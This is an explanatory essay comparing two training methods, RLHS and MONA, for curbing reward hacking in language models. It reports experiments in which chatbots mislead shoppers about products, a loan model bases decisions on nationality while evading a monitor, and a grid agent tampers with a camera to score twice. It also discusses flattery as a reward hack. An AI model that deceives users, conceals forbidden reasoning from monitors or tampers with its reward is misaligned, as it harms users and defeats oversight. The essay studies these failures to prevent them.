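Nobody could have told from the first ratings alone which chatbot served its customers better. With the RLHF chatbot, participants' first ratings of the service did not correlate significantly with how well they did. Outcome bias may have contributed to the drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65, but it cannot explain the difference in utility, which depends on what people bought rather than how they felt about it.

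The study fairly tests whether hindsight discourages misleading advice, but only in an easy case. Participants chose among prepared questions, received replies generated in advance, and did not spend their own money. Buyers learned immediately whether they had what they needed. The chatbots could also see the full catalogue, so the study does not test whether a simulator can forecast results that nobody knows yet.

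There was some evidence that the effect extends beyond shopping. TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, includes questions designed to catch invented answers. Another model's average accuracy on these questions was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after RLHS and 0.43 after RLHF, although both kinds of training used only shopping conversations. RLHS only slightly reduced how much the model changed its answers to suit users' preferences, from 0.685 to 0.667.

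Seeing the result of a choice may not reveal that a better one was available. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The RLHS chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one and claimed it was the only suitable option, so the shopper bought it. The racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Her utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the cheaper model would have given her 1.

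The evaluator in that example had *partial hindsight*, which covered only the purchased product. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns about all the products and so would have learned about the cheaper dishwasher. But if Hájek is right about unperformed acts, no simulator could show everything that would have followed from buying it.

A simulator that is independent of the system's claims can still become inaccurate, because training changes what the system does and the simulator then has to predict results in situations for which it has less evidence. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this problem in a system that makes research proposals and is rewarded according to another model's predictions of how they will turn out. With a fixed predictor, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after 64 training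 steps, reaching about 2.0 by step 96. When the researchers repeatedly corrected the predictor using real results, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128. A developer who uses RLHS over a long training run may therefore still need some real results to correct the simulator.

### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, study *multi-step reward hacking*, in which getting the reward takes at least two steps. For example, a student who sets her own exam can write easy questions and then answer them. Her mark then shows little about how well she knows the subject, even if each question is fair and each answer is correct.

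Their method is *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA). In ordinary RL, the system learns to choose the action at step *i* with the highest average return:

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + …

MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. In MONA, the overseer supplies the estimate of the next state's value that a temporal-difference method would learn from later rewards. The system can still learn plans with many steps, but only if the overseer approves of each step when she considers it.

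The person making the estimate can put a lot of effort into it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could use human ratings, reward models, prediction markets or even whole research projects. But the estimate must not depend on what the action led to.

Their programming experiment shows how much difference this makes. A language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a small reward if the tests are correct, however easy they are, and a larger one if the program passes them. Suppose the program would pass 60 per cent of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and that there is no discounting:

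| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests under ordinary RL | Credit to the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL favours easy tests, whereas MONA favours neither easy nor thorough ones, because the reward for the program does not affect how the model learns to write tests. MONA could favour thorough tests if the overseer also rated thoroughness.

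Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about incentives. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An action gives a system an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training the action. In ordinary RL, such paths run through the current state and every later state and reward, but in MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval.

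So the system has no incentive to arrange its later rewards, but it still has one to make its present action look good. A chatbot trained with MONA could learn to flatter the overseer, for example. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a system may do other things. A step approved for a good reason might happen to make later reward hacking easier, and a model may have learned bad habits before RL began.

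### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in the programming task, a loan task and a small grid game. In the loan task, a language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the applications so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. In the grid game, the system should push one box into a hole, but it can get extra reward by interfering with the camera pointed at the hole.

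| Task | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then a program | High measured reward, but poor programs on separate tests | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Loan decisions | Decisions depended on nationality without alerting the monitor | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Boxes and a camera | The system interfered with the camera and scored twice | The system pushed in one box |

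In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards for each step, so MONA's advantage did not come from extra supervision. To check the loan decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on applications. The system trained by ordinary RL then did much worse, while the MONA system's performance hardly changed.

These tasks were designed to make reward hacking possible and easy to measure. Two of them last only two steps, and the third is a toy problem. It is also unclear how much the monitor encouraged concealment in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got broadly the same results. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began.

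The grid game experiments varied how far ahead the system looked and how accurate the approval was. Looking further ahead made interference with the camera more likely. When approval was very noisy, the system had to look a little further ahead to complete the task, but it could still look far enough ahead to do the task properly without interfering. MONA therefore does not need a perfect overseer, at least in a game this simple.

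### What happens when approval depends on results

An overseer who doubts her own foresight might prefer to see how an action works out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave the model's rewritten application to a copy of a decision-maker that stayed fixed during training, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The trained model was still myopic, yet its rewritten applications again led to decisions that depended on nationality. This happened because the model could influence the fixed copy's decisions, even though it could no longer coordinate with its own later choices.

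They rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on.
3. She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. She finishes the task in a simulator and uses her own result.
5. She lets the system finish the task in a simulator and uses its result.
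6. She lets the system finish the task in reality and uses that result.

The sixth kind of approval is the same as ordinary RL. Their main experiments used the second kind, which they expect will often be the best choice because people can usually recognise a good plan more easily than they can devise one. The third kind already carries a risk, because traders in a prediction market might foresee that an action will earn a high reward without asking whether it does so in an acceptable way.

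The ranking is mostly conjecture, and the one follow-up to test any of it settles little. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the grid game. In the data released with the original paper, ordinary RL led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA never did. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with two small statistical models, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. Approval was the first prediction minus the second.

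In the best run, the system never hacked the reward, but it did what it should only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the ideal overseer. Heath points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. He ran most versions only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. Longer training might produce a useful system or bring the hacking back.

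### Good strategies that nobody foresees

The main drawback of MONA is that a system will not learn good strategies whose merits the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program trained partly by RL, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An expert asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it.

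A system trained on its overseer's approval can do better than one that imitates the overseer. Suppose careless Jill averages about 63 by picking drugs at random, but can correctly value each drug when asked. A system that imitated her would also average about 63, while one trained on her ratings would always prescribe A and average 90. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. If it instead measures how well the best possible policy would do after each action, the system learns a best possible policy.

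Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often a surprising strategy with a high measured reward is a hack. Suppose a brilliant strategy is worth 10 and an undetected hack is worth −100. If *q* is the proportion of such strategies that are hacks, allowing them has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is positive only if *q* is less than 1 in 11. In Go, *q* is practically zero because the rules determine who has won. In work where the reward only roughly matches what the designer wants, *q* could be much higher, and nobody may be able to estimate it.

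### The dispute between the two papers

In their paper's reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues describe flattering or misleading a user as a *single-step* reward hack, which hindsight feedback may reduce. But they argue that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step hacking, and cite the loan experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would keep foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as *scalable oversight*, which means helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided.

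The television example shows why they need those other ways. If a chatbot gives one answer and the shopper rates it immediately, there are no later rewards for MONA to ignore. MONA then rewards the same things as RLHF, including the false claim about set B. RLHF's poor results in the shopping study therefore suggest that foresight approval may also do badly wherever the overseer cannot check the facts.

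The safeguard in RLHS also would not have prevented the hacking in the loan task. RLHS requires the simulated facts about televisions to be independent of what the chatbot tells the shopper. The correct decision on each loan was likewise independent of how the system rewrote the application. But the decision-maker read the rewritten version, just as the shopper reads the chatbot's advice, so the system could influence the decision. An evaluator who learned only that the decision was correct would have approved of the rewrite.

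Hindsight helps when evaluators can recognise a bad result once they see it. A shopper knows whether her television has 8K, but an evaluator looking at a correct loan decision cannot tell from the result how the system reached it. The loan experiment did not test RLHS directly, however, because it used a computed reward instead of people's ratings of the results. Neither team compared the two methods on the same task.

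### Whose probabilities the training uses

RLHS can train a system to follow the prospective standard even though evaluators judge advice by its simulated results, because each result is only a sample of what might happen. If the simulator has no information about which of drugs B and C is the cure, and evaluators rate in proportion to the result, RLHS trains the system to prescribe A, as the prospective standard requires. The simulation corrects a patient's overoptimistic forecast, and luck averages out as it does in ordinary RL.

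The averaging is less reliable when evaluators compare options instead of scoring them. Liang and colleagues collected their training data by asking a simulated customer which of two shops had given better service. For the driver at the blind intersection, speeding is 1 better than slowing down except in the 2 per cent of cases where it ends in a collision. An evaluator who sees one result of each option and always picks the better one will choose speeding in 98 per cent of comparisons. If she follows the usual formula with β equal to 1, she will still choose it about 72 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to either set of choices will wrongly score speeding higher. The developer can avoid this by asking how much better one result is, or by showing the evaluator a representative range of results before she chooses.

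MONA also follows a prospective standard, with probabilities based on the overseer's evidence. This matters when the system knows more than she does. Suppose the system can tell from a scan that B is the cure, but the overseer cannot read the scan. She will rate A at 90 and B at 50, so the system will learn to prescribe A. Ordinary RL, which uses real results, would learn to prescribe whichever drug the scan indicates, as it would with blood type. RLHS would do the same if its simulator could interpret the scans, and would otherwise learn to prescribe A.

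A is right given the overseer's evidence, but B is right given the system's. The system is like the friend who knows where the miners are, except that it gets no credit for being right until it has convinced the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues allow the system to explain an action before the overseer rates it, which could let her learn what the scan means. But they warn that explanations also make single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation can be false.

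### Use since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 but did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still handle most reward hacking by monitoring their systems and correcting the rewards. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and monitoring could not be relied on to find them all. No major laboratory appears to have announced that it trains its public models with either MONA or RLHS.

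Simulated results have become more common in training, though not always for the purpose Liang and colleagues intended. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates environments, such as search engines, for agents to practise in. When it simulates a search engine, it has the answer the agent is looking for and must not reveal it in unrelated search results. RLHS has the opposite problem, because its simulator must not take its facts from the system being trained.

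Other recent methods use the kind of feedback that MONA rules out. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "hindsight teacher" reassesses each of an agent's actions after seeing what it led to, and training moves the agent's choices towards the teacher's. After a task ends, *RELACE* (2026) calculates how much more probable each action would have been if the same model had been given the final outcome. It uses that change in probability to help determine how much credit the action gets. Both methods give detailed feedback without requiring a person to foresee anything, so neither limits an agent to plans that a person would have approved.
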